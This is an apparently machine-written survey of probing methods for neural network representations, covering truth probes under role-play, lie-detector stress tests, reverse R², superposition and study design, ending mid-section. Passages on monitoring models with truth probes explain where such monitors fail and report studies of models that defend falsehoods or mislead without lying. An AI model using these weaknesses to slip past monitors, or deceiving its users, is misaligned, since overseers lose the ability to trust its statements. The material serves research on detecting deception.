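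The best method recovered 89 per cent of the difference in AUROC between the untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and used to rank Bob's hardest ones. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's own answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. This was a recovery of about 75 per cent of the difference.

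Probes in the middle layers usually matched the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. But even the last layer contained the correct answer, since a new probe trained there on Bob's prompts with correct labels did almost as well as one trained on Alice's. A probe can therefore fail to transfer to a new context even when the information is still linearly decodable.

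Unlike Gemma in the chakras conversation, these models were fine-tuned to make a narrow exception tied to a name. They could learn it by computing the answer normally and changing only the output. Most of them also learned it through a small adjustment to their weights. When fine-tuning could change all the weights, the best method's recovery in the harder test fell from 76 to 69 per cent across the models compared. The results show that a model can retain the correct answer while giving a wrong one, but not that it always does.

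### Changed estimate, changed role or expected answer?

The reversals in Gemma have three plausible explanations. The conversation may have changed the model's estimate of what is true, the model may represent what is true according to the role it is playing, or the probe may have tracked the expected answer all along. The table compares the last two explanations with the probes' behaviour on questions about general facts (first two rows) and chakras (third row). A plus means the correct answer scores higher, and a minus means the incorrect one does.

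| Context | Actual truth | Role's view | Expected answer | First probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier text | + | + | + | + | + |
| Opposite day | + | + | − | − | + |
| Chakras conversation | + | − | − | − | − |

The first probe matches the expected answer in every row, while the retrained probe matches the speaker's view. A speaker on opposite day still knows the truth, so training on opposite day separates the truth from the expected answer but not from the speaker's view. The truth and the speaker's view differ in the chakras conversation, where the speaker appears to believe the false claims.

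The retrained probe doesn't completely rule out the expected-answer explanation. The model might represent the expected answer along one direction in ordinary conversation and along another on opposite day. A linear probe could then read the first direction normally and the second with its sign reversed. It would be accurate in both training conditions but still follow the expected answer in the chakras conversation.

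The results in the retrained probe's column could also mean that the model changed its estimate of what is true. But that is hard to reconcile with the argument between two models, in which the probe's output switched with each speaker, so Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation. The weak effect of stories fits role-play too, although a text labelled as fiction could also have little effect on a model that was updating its estimates.

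Behaviour can also help separate the explanations. If the model's estimate had changed, the model should defend the new claim when challenged and use it in further reasoning. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with historical characters such as Darwin. They compared false statements that each character would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. On their scale, 0 is a truth probe's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones.

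Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to speak as these characters raised the score of the falsehoods the characters believed by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended those claims 14 per cent of the time, and it often retracted them while staying in character. A more intensive character-training method raised the score by about 0.12 and the defence rate to 62 per cent. In models trained on harmful advice until they became broadly misaligned, the score for falsehoods that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the models defended false claims 56 per cent of the time across all the topics tested. Training can therefore change something closer to the model's own estimate of what is true, which ordinary role-play mostly leaves unchanged.

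However, the scores reflect more than belief. Before the character fine-tuning, the falsehoods that the characters believed already scored about 0.38, which suggests that the probe partly tracks how plausible a statement sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track likelihood or coherence.

### A probe that withstands role-play

The strongest evidence that models keep the correct answer during role-play comes from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). They gave three models short instructions to play characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a British wizard, then asked 1,486 questions on which the character's view was false. The models had already shown they could answer these questions correctly as ordinary assistants.

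If every false answer comes from a character and every true answer from the assistant, a probe can succeed by detecting the character. The researchers therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same character instruction. To separate truth from obedience, they told the model to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The probe then had to rank "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, above "[11]", which is incorrect but in the requested brackets. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

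| What the probe's training examples contrast | Each answer after its own instruction | Both answers after the character instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and dishonest answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
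| True and false statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row is the researchers' own probe. Some of its training examples included an instruction to give the wrong answer, but the labels still marked the factually correct answer as true. Apart from these examples, it had nearly the same design as the probe in the first row. The researchers' probe also scored at least 0.90 on average in both role-play tests with Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. In these short role-plays, the models evidently retained a linearly decodable version of the answer they would give as an assistant, even while contradicting it.

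Von Klinski and colleagues also tried to separate a character's belief from the expected answer. They told the model that a character named Nora privately thought 7 × 6 was 13, but that the reply didn't have to agree with her. In Llama, four of the earlier probes ranked the correct answer first nearly every time, while one always ranked Nora's answer first. Different "truth probes" in the same model can therefore track different things.

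Von Klinski and colleagues' success seems to conflict with the result from Lampinen and colleagues' retrained probe, since both probes used examples in which the model had to answer wrongly, and both groups tested Gemma 3 27B. One possible reason is that the roles differed in depth. After a one-line instruction, the model may still represent an actor who knows the facts, whereas several turns of conversation in a committed role may make the speaker's view harder to separate from the facts. The groups also read activations at different tokens and used different kinds of answers. Fictional characters were hardest for von Klinski and colleagues' probe, which scored only 0.69 for the British wizard in Gemma 3 when both answers followed the character instruction.

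Researchers could test these possibilities by applying von Klinski and colleagues' probe to the chakras conversation. They could also train a new probe on some of the reversed questions in that conversation, labeled with the correct answers, and test it on others. If the new probe succeeded, it would show that the model had kept the correct answers and that the old probe was reading the wrong part of the model's representations. To distinguish a role's belief from the expected answer, researchers could tell the character in the conversation to lie about the topic. The representation would then switch to the truth if it encodes the expected answer, but still match the false belief if it encodes the role's view.

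### Monitoring a model by its truth probe

A developer might use a truth probe to interrupt a model whenever the probe classifies one of the model's claims as false. But if the probe tracks what fits the model's role rather than what is true, it would score false claims as true in conversations where the model has adopted a user's delusion or drifted into a harmful character. Testing the probe on general facts in the same conversation wouldn't reveal the problem, since the model's representations of those facts stayed stable in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

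Training the probe on more contexts helps, but developers can only include the confusions they have thought of. In Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confusions, but only 0.17 when both answers followed a character instruction. It must therefore have relied on something those tests missed.

A monitor also needs a threshold that means the same thing in every conversation. Neither the margin score nor the AUROC for answers in one shared context tests this, because both depend only on differences between answers. Sturgeon and colleagues found that chat formatting shifted their probes' absolute scores, so they reported relative changes. Deeper character training rotated the truth direction itself considerably, to an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the original. Developers would need to recheck a probe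 whenever they trained the model further.

One way to reduce the influence of a role is to copy a claim out of the conversation and probe it with no earlier text. This would work for claims such as "the Earth is flat", but not for "I have deleted the file", which can't be judged without the conversation. Another option is to look for unusual activations instead of false statements. Mallen and colleagues combined probe outputs from all layers and measured how far each new case lay from Alice's easy questions. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without using examples of untruthful answers. However, it detects unusual processing, so it might also flag an honest answer to an unusual question.

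Any such monitor should also do better than asking the model. Researchers at Anthropic found that models classifying their own statements as truthful or not achieved an average AUROC of 0.82, while the best technique they tried reached 0.88. Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models can reliably mislead without stating anything false.

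## What does the success or failure of a probe show?

Truth probes trained on different examples gave opposite results for the same model, so a probe's score depends on its training examples as well as on the network. It also depends on the quantity the researcher tries to decode and the kind of function the probe can compute. Any of these three choices can produce a high score for a network that has learned little, or a low score for one that represents the quantity accurately.

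### When the probe learns the task by itself

Most English words nearly always belong to the same part of speech. A probe that can identify the input word could therefore memorise each word's usual part of speech and appear to find grammar in the network. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict them. Nothing about language determines these tags, so the probe can only succeed by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

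Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo, a language model of the time.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random tags. Its high score on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. But even the linear probe memorised most of the random tags. The probe that fitted 26 numbers perfectly in Llama is an extreme case of the same problem.

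Selectivity can also be hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word has the same random tag wherever it appears, so the control task lacks the ambiguity of real language and may be trivially easy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that the probes' accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the network had random weights. It should have changed little if it depended only on the probe. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the layer makes each word easy to identify, rather than that the probe is too powerful. This may be why ELMo's first layer scored slightly higher than its second on parts of speech (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but had lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

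### When a random network would do as well

A linear probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. If a layer's weights are random, each of its activations is an arbitrary nonlinear function ψ of the input. One can often write a smooth quantity s as an average over all the functions that such a layer might have contained, each with its own coefficient β:

s(x) = E[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)],

where ω stands for the random weights behind one activation. A real layer contains d functions drawn from this collection. If a linear probe gives the i-th function the weight β(ωᵢ)/d, it replaces the average over the whole collection with the average over a sample, much as a poll estimates the opinion of a population. Kutluozen and colleagues show that the expected squared error is then at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest absolute value an activation can have and R measures how complicated the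 quantity is relative to the random functions. Doubling the width of the layer halves this bound, and no training is necessary.

Kutluozen and colleagues used a simulation to check how wide a layer has to be for linear probes to recover a point's coordinates. They drew points from a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1, used random cosine functions to turn each point into 256 numbers, and fed these numbers to small nonlinear networks. Some networks kept their random initial weights, while others learned to output the coordinates. At a width of about 100 units, linear probes already recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from both kinds of network.

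### How much of a layer concerns the quantity?

To distinguish the two kinds of network, Kutluozen and colleagues define a linear world model. Let f(x) be the list of activations for input x, and let z̃(x) be the world quantities, rescaled so that each has a variance of 1 and none correlates with another. The network has a linear world model of these quantities, with residual level σ², if

f(x) = **W** z̃(x) + **μ** + **ε**(x), with E|**ε**|² ≤ σ²|**W**|²,

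where the remainder **ε** is uncorrelated with the quantities. The term |**W**|², the sum of the squared entries of **W**, is the variance in the activations that the quantities account for. If σ² is 0, the activations are an exact linear function of the quantities. If σ² is 1, the quantities may account for as little as half of the variance.

Reverse R² turns an ordinary probe around and measures how well a linear function of the quantities z predicts the activations:

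reverse R² = 1 − E|f − **W**ᵣz − **μ**|² / E|f − E f|²,

where **W**ᵣ and **μ** are the weights and constants that make the error smallest. This is the share of all the variance in the activations that the quantities account for linearly. Suppose that two of a layer's 100 activations equal the two quantities, and the other 98 have the same variance but are uncorrelated with them. A probe can read off the two relevant activations, so forward R² is 1, but reverse R² is only 2/100, or 0.02.

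In the simulation with 1,024 units, forward R² was close to 1 for every network. Reverse R² was about 0.2 for the random networks, 0.78 for those trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and 0.99 for those trained with it. According to Kutluozen and colleagues, a readout needs large weights to extract a quantity from a direction in which the activations hardly vary, so penalizing those weights encourages the network to represent the quantity along its main directions of variation.

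Reverse R² measures how prominent a quantity is in a layer's activations, not how accurately they encode it. The layer with 100 activations has a reverse R² of 0.02, yet it encodes both quantities exactly, preserving their order and distances. A low value rules out a linear world model as Kutluozen and colleagues define it, but it doesn't show that the network distorts the quantity or scales it to a task.

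The highest possible value also varies between networks. If the quantities have r independent dimensions, a linear function of them can vary along at most r directions in the layer. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d be the variances of the activations along their principal components, the directions of greatest variation. Reverse R² can't exceed

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

The highest possible reverse R², C_r, is low for a network that spreads its activity over many directions, even if the network represents the quantities perfectly. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report reverse R² as a share of C_r.

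Spectral concentration measures how well the quantities linearly predict the layer's first r principal components. The score is the average share of each component's variance that the quantities predict, after the components are rescaled to equal variance. A score of 1 means that all r components are linear functions of the quantities. This measure worked less well in the simulation, where random networks with 1,024 units scored 0.71.

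### A pretrained vision model between the extremes

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, a Meta vision model trained on unlabeled images. They drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in an underwater style and 10,000 in a Western style. Each scene contained four people and two animals, and the probes had to recover each figure's horizontal position and depth. The comparison network had the same architecture but random weights.

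| Measure | DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling (underwater scenes) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with true positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true positions, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The correlations come from activations averaged over the parts of the image, and the other results come from a single list of activations that summarises the whole image.

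Researchers would usually take DINOv3's forward R² of 0.88 as good evidence that the model represents positions linearly, but the positions account for only 18 per cent of the variance in its activations. That share is far higher than in the random network and far lower than in the simulated networks trained with weight decay. It makes sense for a general-purpose model to represent more than the 12 positions. Within the DINOv3 family, the activations of larger models predicted the positions better, but the positions accounted for less of the activations' variance. From the smallest model to the largest, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 and reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

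The last row of the table comes from a transfer test. Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe on scenes in one style and applied it to the other, after subtracting each style's average activations. The correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.65, so the directions that encode position partly carried over. The scale didn't carry over, and on the summary activations the transferred probe had an R² of −58.8, far worse than guessing the average. After they refitted the scale of its output on half of the scenes in the new style, R² rose to 0.16 or 0.31, depending on which style the probe was trained on. The directions that encode position are therefore similar in both styles, but the mapping from activations to position differs.

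Other results make these measures harder to interpret. Kutluozen and colleagues ran the same analysis on the pixels of the cartoon scenes, reduced to 32 by 32. Forward R² was 0.995, and reverse R² was 0.17, or 0.42 of its ceiling. By these measures, the image is about as close to a linear world model as DINOv3's summary of it. Each cartoon figure moved only within its own lane, which probably makes its position easy to read from the pixels.

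On the image datasets dSprites and 3D Shapes, random weights produced a higher reverse R² than DINOv3's trained weights (0.61 against 0.09 on dSprites, and 0.67 against 0.11 on 3D Shapes). These images show a single object on a plain background, so the object's position, size and colour account for much of the variation between pixels. A random network that stays close to its input preserves that variation. The comparison also depended on how the researchers encoded the quantities. On 3D Shapes, DINOv3 scored 0.56 lower than the random network when they represented angles by sines and cosines and left out object categories, but 0.08 higher when they gave every quantity a simple index.

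Tests of transfer also need an untrained network for comparison. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the correlation across styles was 0.34, only slightly higher than the 0.31 for the same architecture with random weights.

Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that reverse R² and spectral concentration undervalue two kinds of faithful code, sparse and curved. In a sparse code, a feature is active for only a few inputs and so contributes little variance. In a curved code, the activations follow a curve as the feature changes. For example, if a layer represents an angle θ between 0 and 360 degrees as a point on a circle, with activations cos θ and sin θ, it encodes only the angle. Yet when the angles are spread evenly over that range, a linear function of θ explains only about 30 per cent of the variance in the activations. The curve on which Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters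 would be undervalued for the same reason.

### Answers carried over from the input

A network may also pass its input along in a form that lets the probe compute the answer. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) examined this for Bayesian posteriors in *When sufficiency is insufficient*. A posterior is the probability distribution over the possible values of a quantity, given the evidence. Neuroscientists want to know whether brains represent posteriors because a posterior contains both a best estimate and its uncertainty.

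In one of their tasks, two groups of 50 simulated neurons fire in response to the same stimulus z, and a network has to estimate z. The strength of each group's responses varies from trial to trial, like the contrast of an image, and stronger responses are more informative. If the network represented the posterior, a second network could combine that posterior with the responses of a third group of neurons. Orhan and Ma had reported in 2017 that networks trained on two groups could be reused in this way without retraining, and took this as evidence that the networks represented uncertainty.

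Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a "copycat" layer, which merely copies its input, would pass the same test. The reason is visible in the mathematics. Suppose that neuron i fires xᵢ spikes, which follow a Poisson distribution with mean νgᵢ(z), where ν is the strength of the responses. If every value of z is equally likely in advance and the total expected firing doesn't depend on z, then

ln p(z | **x**) = Σᵢ xᵢ ln gᵢ(z) + constant.

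The constant doesn't depend on z, and the coefficients ln gᵢ(z) don't depend on the trial. The logarithm of the posterior is therefore a weighted sum of the raw spike counts, which a linear probe can compute without the network. Kalburge and Lengyel use the term "readout fallacy" for the mistake of attributing this computation to the network.

They propose also testing whether the layer has discarded what the posterior doesn't need. One probe is trained to decode the posterior from the layer, and another to reconstruct the input. If the layer had computed the posterior and kept nothing else, the first probe would do well and the second badly. In the trained networks, the first probe decoded the posterior with reasonable accuracy, but the second usually reconstructed the input about as well as it did from the copycat. The same was true in a harder task, where the two groups responded to different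 stimuli and the network had to estimate the sum of the stimuli.

However, networks that tracked a moving quantity over 40 time steps didn't need a decodable posterior to perform well. They made accurate estimates with only 13 hidden units, too few to store the whole sequence. Yet posteriors were considerably harder to decode from them than from a copycat that stored only recent inputs, and decoding got worse during training.

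Kalburge and Lengyel conclude that these networks recode their inputs instead of representing probabilities. The test supports a slightly weaker claim, because a layer can contain both a computed posterior and a copy of the input, and training without noise or a penalty on activity puts little pressure on a network to discard the copy. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with a "weak" kind of probabilistic representation, in which the posterior is easy to read linearly while other information remains elsewhere in the layer. They found no consistent evidence for that either. When the task was to estimate a sum, the posterior was easier to read linearly from the network than from the copycat, but training had not significantly narrowed the gap between linear and nonlinear probes.

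### Emphasis that a model can't report

Comparing layers of the same network can show that a probe depends on something the network computed. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) used audiobook recordings in which software had rated the emphasis on each word at one of three levels, based on pitch, loudness and duration. A model can predict some of this from the text alone, because readers usually stress content words more than words like "the". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis probed Qwen3.8 27B and also asked it directly about emphasis.

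| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each word's most common level in the training data | 62.0% |
| Linear probe before the first layer | 62.9% |
| Linear probe on the best layer | 66.7% |
| Asking the model, no examples | 58.6% |
| Asking the model, 500 examples | 62.0% |

Before the first layer, the activations identify each word but carry no information about its context, so the rise from 62.9 to 66.7 per cent must come from something the model computed about the sentence. A more powerful probe would have hidden this because it could learn about context by itself. A recurrent network given random word vectors, with no language model, reached 66.6 per cent in this way.

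The model's answers also reflected the context, but less well than the probe's. For words that readers emphasise in some sentences and not in others, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.69, the prompted model 0.63 and the probe before the first layer 0.52. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested whether the model merely misjudged the boundaries between the three levels. Recalibrating its probabilities on 500 labelled sentences raised its accuracy only from 62.0 to 62.3 per cent. Asking the model which words a reader would make longest and loudest didn't help either.

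This gap could arise even if the model never computes where the emphasis falls, because the probe learned from more than 116,000 labelled recordings how to combine the model's features into a prediction of emphasis. The model may represent grammar, position and what the text has already mentioned without ever combining them in that way. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use "represented" to mean only "linearly decodable". They think the model's answers probably reflect a plausible reading of the sentence rather than the one in the recording. Even two people reading the same text agreed on the level of emphasis for only 64 per cent of the words.

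A probe may also find information that later layers never use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing.

### How a probe can miss an accurate code

A low score is just as ambiguous, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong target. In the Othello case, probes were trained to classify pieces as black or white, but the network encoded them as "mine" or "yours".

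A probe can also score poorly because of its settings. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained every probe with the same penalty on large weights, the random version of DINOv3 had a forward R² of only 0.33. Its activations varied much less than those of the trained model, so a probe needed larger weights to read them, which the penalty discouraged. When they chose the penalty separately for each network, the random version's forward R² doubled to 0.66, while the trained model's rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. The gap between the two shrank from 0.55 to 0.25, so more than half of the original gap was an artefact of the shared penalty.

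A linear probe also fails if the network encodes a quantity in a form that a weighted sum can't recover it from. For example, if two activations encode an angle θ as cos θ and sin θ, they determine it exactly, but the best linear prediction of θ from them has an R² of only about 0.61, because the prediction can't jump from 360 back to 0 degrees. Kutluozen and colleagues found this problem when they probed DINOv3 for the hue of cartoon faces, which is also circular. The predictions bent away from the true values at both ends of the scale. Probing for the sine and cosine of the angle instead removes the problem.

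Researchers can't always guess the right form of probe in advance. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than comparable linear probes in several languages. But researchers need to check a nonlinear probe's extra accuracy with the same controls as any other probing success.

Some probe failures are hard to explain even with the right controls. When an image contained one cartoon face, linear probes on DINOv3 recovered the positions and sizes of its parts almost perfectly. When it contained two, labelled left and right by their relative positions, R² stayed below about 0.45 for every quantity. DINOv3 may not keep each face's features together, or it may do so in a form that a linear probe can't use. Which face is on the left depends on both faces' positions, and a weighted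 sum can't switch between the faces when their order changes.

### Features that share directions

A network may also represent more features than it has activations, which researchers call superposition. This can work if only a few features are active for any one input.

A layer with two activations can represent three features without losing information if no feature's strength is negative and at most two features are active at a time. Suppose feature 1 adds its strength z₁ along the direction (1, 0), and the other two add theirs along directions 120 degrees to either side. Every pattern of activations then lies between two of these directions. Those two directions identify the active features, and their strengths can then be calculated from the activations.

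Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe for z₁ on inputs in which only features 1 and 2 occur. The weights (1, 0.58) recover z₁ perfectly. But when feature 3 is active, the same probe outputs z₁ − z₃. If features 1 and 3 both have a strength of 0.8, the output is 0, as if feature 1 were absent. No other weights would solve the problem, because only a probe with both weights at zero would be unaffected by features 2 and 3.

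Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, express this as a difference between linear representation and linear accessibility. The activations are a linear function of the features, but no linear function of the activations recovers them. They compare how many activations a layer needs if it has n possible features and k of them are active at once. Leaving out constants, nonlinear methods need about

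k ln(n/k),

whereas linear probes need about

(k²/ln k) ln(n/k).

Recovering a million features, with 100 active at a time, takes about 920 activations if the method is nonlinear and about 20,000 if it is linear. A typical language model has 4,096 activations at each position in a layer, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but not linear. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves a lower bound of this kind for linear probes and shows that adding a constant and a nonlinear activation function to the probe hardly reduces the number of activations needed.

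The conclusion depends heavily on k. If only 10 of the million features were active at once, the formula for linear probes would give about 500, well within the capacity of an ordinary layer. Nobody knows the right values of n and k for a real language model. The bound also applies to recovering every feature in every allowed combination, so a probe could still read one prominent feature well.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the effect on artificial data by withholding certain combinations of features from training. On these new combinations, linear probes were right 83 per cent of the time with up to 500 features. A method that learned the features' directions and then searched for a few active features to explain each set of activations was right 92 per cent of the time. Given the true directions, this method reached about 97 per cent even with 10,000 features, but the directions were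 so hard to learn at that size that it did worse than linear probes when it had to learn them. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features in language models, were not consistently better than probing the activations directly.

There is no comparable result for a real language model. On eight text-classification datasets, linear probes on Google's Gemma-2-2B averaged 95.6 per cent and the search method averaged 95.8 per cent. These datasets don't withhold known combinations of concepts, so researchers can't use them to test for the failure expected from superposition. Superposition could explain why a particular probe fails, but researchers would have to show this in each case. It could also make a probe's success misleading. The probe for feature 1, for example, scored perfectly until feature 3 appeared.

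### Misreadings and how to check for them

| Result | Mistaken conclusion | What may be happening | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | The activations encode the quantity | The probe memorised the answers | Use random labels and test on items left out of training |
| High score | Training produced the code | Random weights or the raw input would do as well | Run the same probe on an untrained copy and on the input |
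| High score | The network computed the quantity | The probe computed it from other information | Compare with earlier layers and test how much of the input is still decodable |
| High score | The quantity dominates the layer | It accounts for little of the variance | Compare reverse R² with its ceiling |
| High score | The probe works in every context | The direction or scale changes, or other features interfere | Apply the probe unchanged to new contexts and combinations |
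| High score | The network uses the information | Later layers ignore it | Intervene on the activations |
| Low score | The information is absent | The network encodes a related quantity | Probe for alternatives, such as relative coordinates |
| Low score | The information is absent | The code is curved or needs a nonlinear readout | Change the form of the target, or use a nonlinear probe with random labels as a control |
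| Low score | The information is absent | Many features share the same directions | Search for a few active features that explain the activations |
| Low score | The information is absent | The penalty is too strong or the examples too few | Tune the penalty for each network and add examples |
| Low score in a new context | The network lost the information | The code changed | Train a new probe in that context |
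| Low reverse R² | The code is inaccurate | Other features vary more, or the code is sparse or curved | Check forward R² and fit a curve |

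## How should a study be designed to tell accurate from task-scaled codes?

A probe that predicts a quantity perfectly in one context can't show whether the code is absolute or scaled to that context. Suppose a network receives pictures of bars and has to report the length s of the marked bar. In some pictures the longest bar is 40 units long, and in others it is 100. If a layer encodes the marked bar as x = s/max, where max is the length of the longest bar, the probe ŝ = 40x recovers every length in the first kind of picture and ŝ = 100x recovers every length in the second. Forward R² is 1 in both, as it would be for an absolute code. To tell the two codes apart, researchers have to change the context while keeping the length the same.

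### List the candidate codes and their predictions

Before looking at activations, researchers should write down the codes they consider possible and what each one predicts. The table lists these predictions for a probe trained only on pictures whose longest bar is 100, then applied unchanged to a bar of 30 in a picture whose longest bar is 40. For the two logarithmic codes, the probe predicts ln s, and the table shows its output converted back to a length. In the last row, s is a position instead of a length, and the code represents position relative to an agent that stands at 0 in the training pictures and at 20 in the new one.

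| Code | Probe's reading for s = 30 | Change from the training context |
|---|---|---|
| s/100 | 30 | None |
| ln s | 30 | None |
| s/max | 75 | Readings 2.5 times as large |
| ln(s/max) | 75 | Readings of ln s higher by 0.92 |
| s − r (r is the agent's position) | 10 | Readings lower by 20 |

The first two codes give the same readings here, but researchers can distinguish them by how the activations are spaced within a single context.

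Cacioli's preregistered comparison of number codes included a permutation test because the 325 distances between 26 numbers aren't independent measurements. But every code it compared was a fixed curve, so even if one clearly fit best, the comparison couldn't show whether the scale depends on the other numbers in the context.

### Vary the quantity and the context independently

In ordinary data, the quantity and the context tend to change together. Suppose the marked bar is equally likely to have any length s from 0 to max, and both kinds of picture are equally common. A layer might encode the relative length x in one activation and max in another, with neither encoding the absolute length s. The weighted sum 70x + 0.5max − 35 would still predict s across all the pictures with an R² of 0.89. A high score on a mixture of contexts is therefore weak evidence for an absolute code.

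A crossed design avoids this by combining every length with every context. The marked bar could range from 5 to 40 in steps of 5, and the longest bar could be 40, 60, 100 or 400. The marked bar can't exceed 40 because that is the length of the longest bar in the smallest context.

Researchers also need to choose the other bars carefully, because changing the longest bar may change the marked bar's rank. If the other lengths are spread evenly between 0 and max, a bar of 30 exceeds 75 per cent of them when max is 40 and 30 per cent when max is 100. A code for rank would then look exactly like s/max. Researchers can separate the two by adding one bar of 100 to a picture of short bars. The marked bar may still be the second longest, but s/max falls to 0.3. To separate s/max from a range-normalised code, they can raise the shortest bar from 0 to 20 while keeping max at 40. This leaves s/max at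 0.75 but lowers the range-normalised code from 0.75 to 0.5.

For a language model, the context might be the other numbers in the prompt, the instruction or the earlier conversation. Since a conversation can reverse the output of a truth probe, researchers testing one should place the same statements, half of them true, after each conversation.

### Apply the probe without retraining it

If the layer encodes a bar's length s as x = s/max, a probe trained where max is 100 learns the rule ŝ = 100x. When max is 40, a bar of length 30 has the code 0.75, so the probe outputs 75. Plotted against the true lengths, the probe's outputs have a slope of 2.5, whereas an absolute code would give a slope of 1.

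The readings correlate perfectly with the true lengths, but they are so far off that R² is −8 if the lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 40. A very negative R² in a new context therefore doesn't show that the information is missing. Researchers need to report the slope and offset of the readings, because a high correlation doesn't show that the scale is the same.

Kutluozen and colleagues subtracted each drawing style's average activations before transferring their probes, which suited their question about directions. In a test of scale, however, subtracting each context's averages would make two of the codes in the table, ln(s/max) and s − r, look absolute. The marked bars in a crossed design have the same average length in every context, so the subtraction would remove the whole shift that either code produces.

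A fixed code can also produce a misleading slope if the probe has the wrong form. Suppose a layer encodes ln s in every context and a researcher fits a linear probe for s on lengths spread evenly from 0 to 100. On lengths from 0 to 40, a line fitted to the probe's readings has a slope of about 1.9, even though the code hasn't changed. Comparing the readings for the same bar in the two contexts avoids this problem, because a fixed code gives identical readings whatever the probe's form.

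Running the transfer in both directions helps to separate a change of scale from a change of direction. If only the scale changes, a probe trained where max is 40 has a slope of 0.4 when applied where max is 100, which is the reciprocal of 2.5. If the code keeps its scale but moves to a new direction in the activations, both slopes fall below 1. In the simplest case, each probe's weights point along the direction of the code it was trained on. If k is the change of scale and θ the angle between the two directions, the slopes are

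k cos θ and (cos θ)/k.

Slopes of 2 and 0.32, for example, would give k = √(2/0.32) = 2.5 and cos θ = √(2 × 0.32) = 0.8.

### Measure partial scaling and test it in new contexts

The slope may fall between 1 and 2.5, as it would if a network adapted only partly to the range. One way to describe such a code is

x = s/max^γ,

where γ is 0 for an absolute code and 1 for full scaling. A probe trained where max is 100 multiplies x by 100^γ, so its readings where max is 40 have a slope of (100/40)^γ. A measured slope of 1.6 then gives

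γ = ln 1.6 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.51.

This exponent only illustrates how to quantify partial scaling and is not an established measure. Any slope between 1 and 2.5 gives a value of γ, whether or not the code has this form. The table compares this form with two other codes that also produce a slope of 1.6. One adds an absolute code to a scaled one, as in the earlier example of partly adapted value neurons. The other divides by max plus a constant, which resembles divisive normalisation.

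| Code | Slope, max = 40 | Slope, max = 60 | Slope, max = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s/max^0.51 | 1.6 | 1.30 | 0.49 |
| 0.6(s/100) + 0.4(s/max) | 1.6 | 1.27 | 0.70 |
| s/(60 + max) | 1.6 | 1.33 | 0.35 |

The three codes predict almost the same readings at 60, but at 400 they predict readings of about 15, 21 and 10 for a bar of 30. Researchers should therefore fit each form on some contexts and test its predictions in others, including at least one far outside the fitted range. However, a network that has never received pictures from such an extreme context may fail for unrelated reasons.

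Researchers must also choose the layer, neuron or direction without using the held-out contexts. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) examines how Qwen3 models choose a number from a stated range when any number in it is a valid answer. On newly worded prompts asking Qwen3-4B for a number from 1 to 40, setting one neuron to zero raised the share of 17s from 2 to 77 per cent. Huang and Liu had selected the neuron using the same range, so they treat this result as a test of new wordings, not of new ranges.

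### Look for a second code in the same layer

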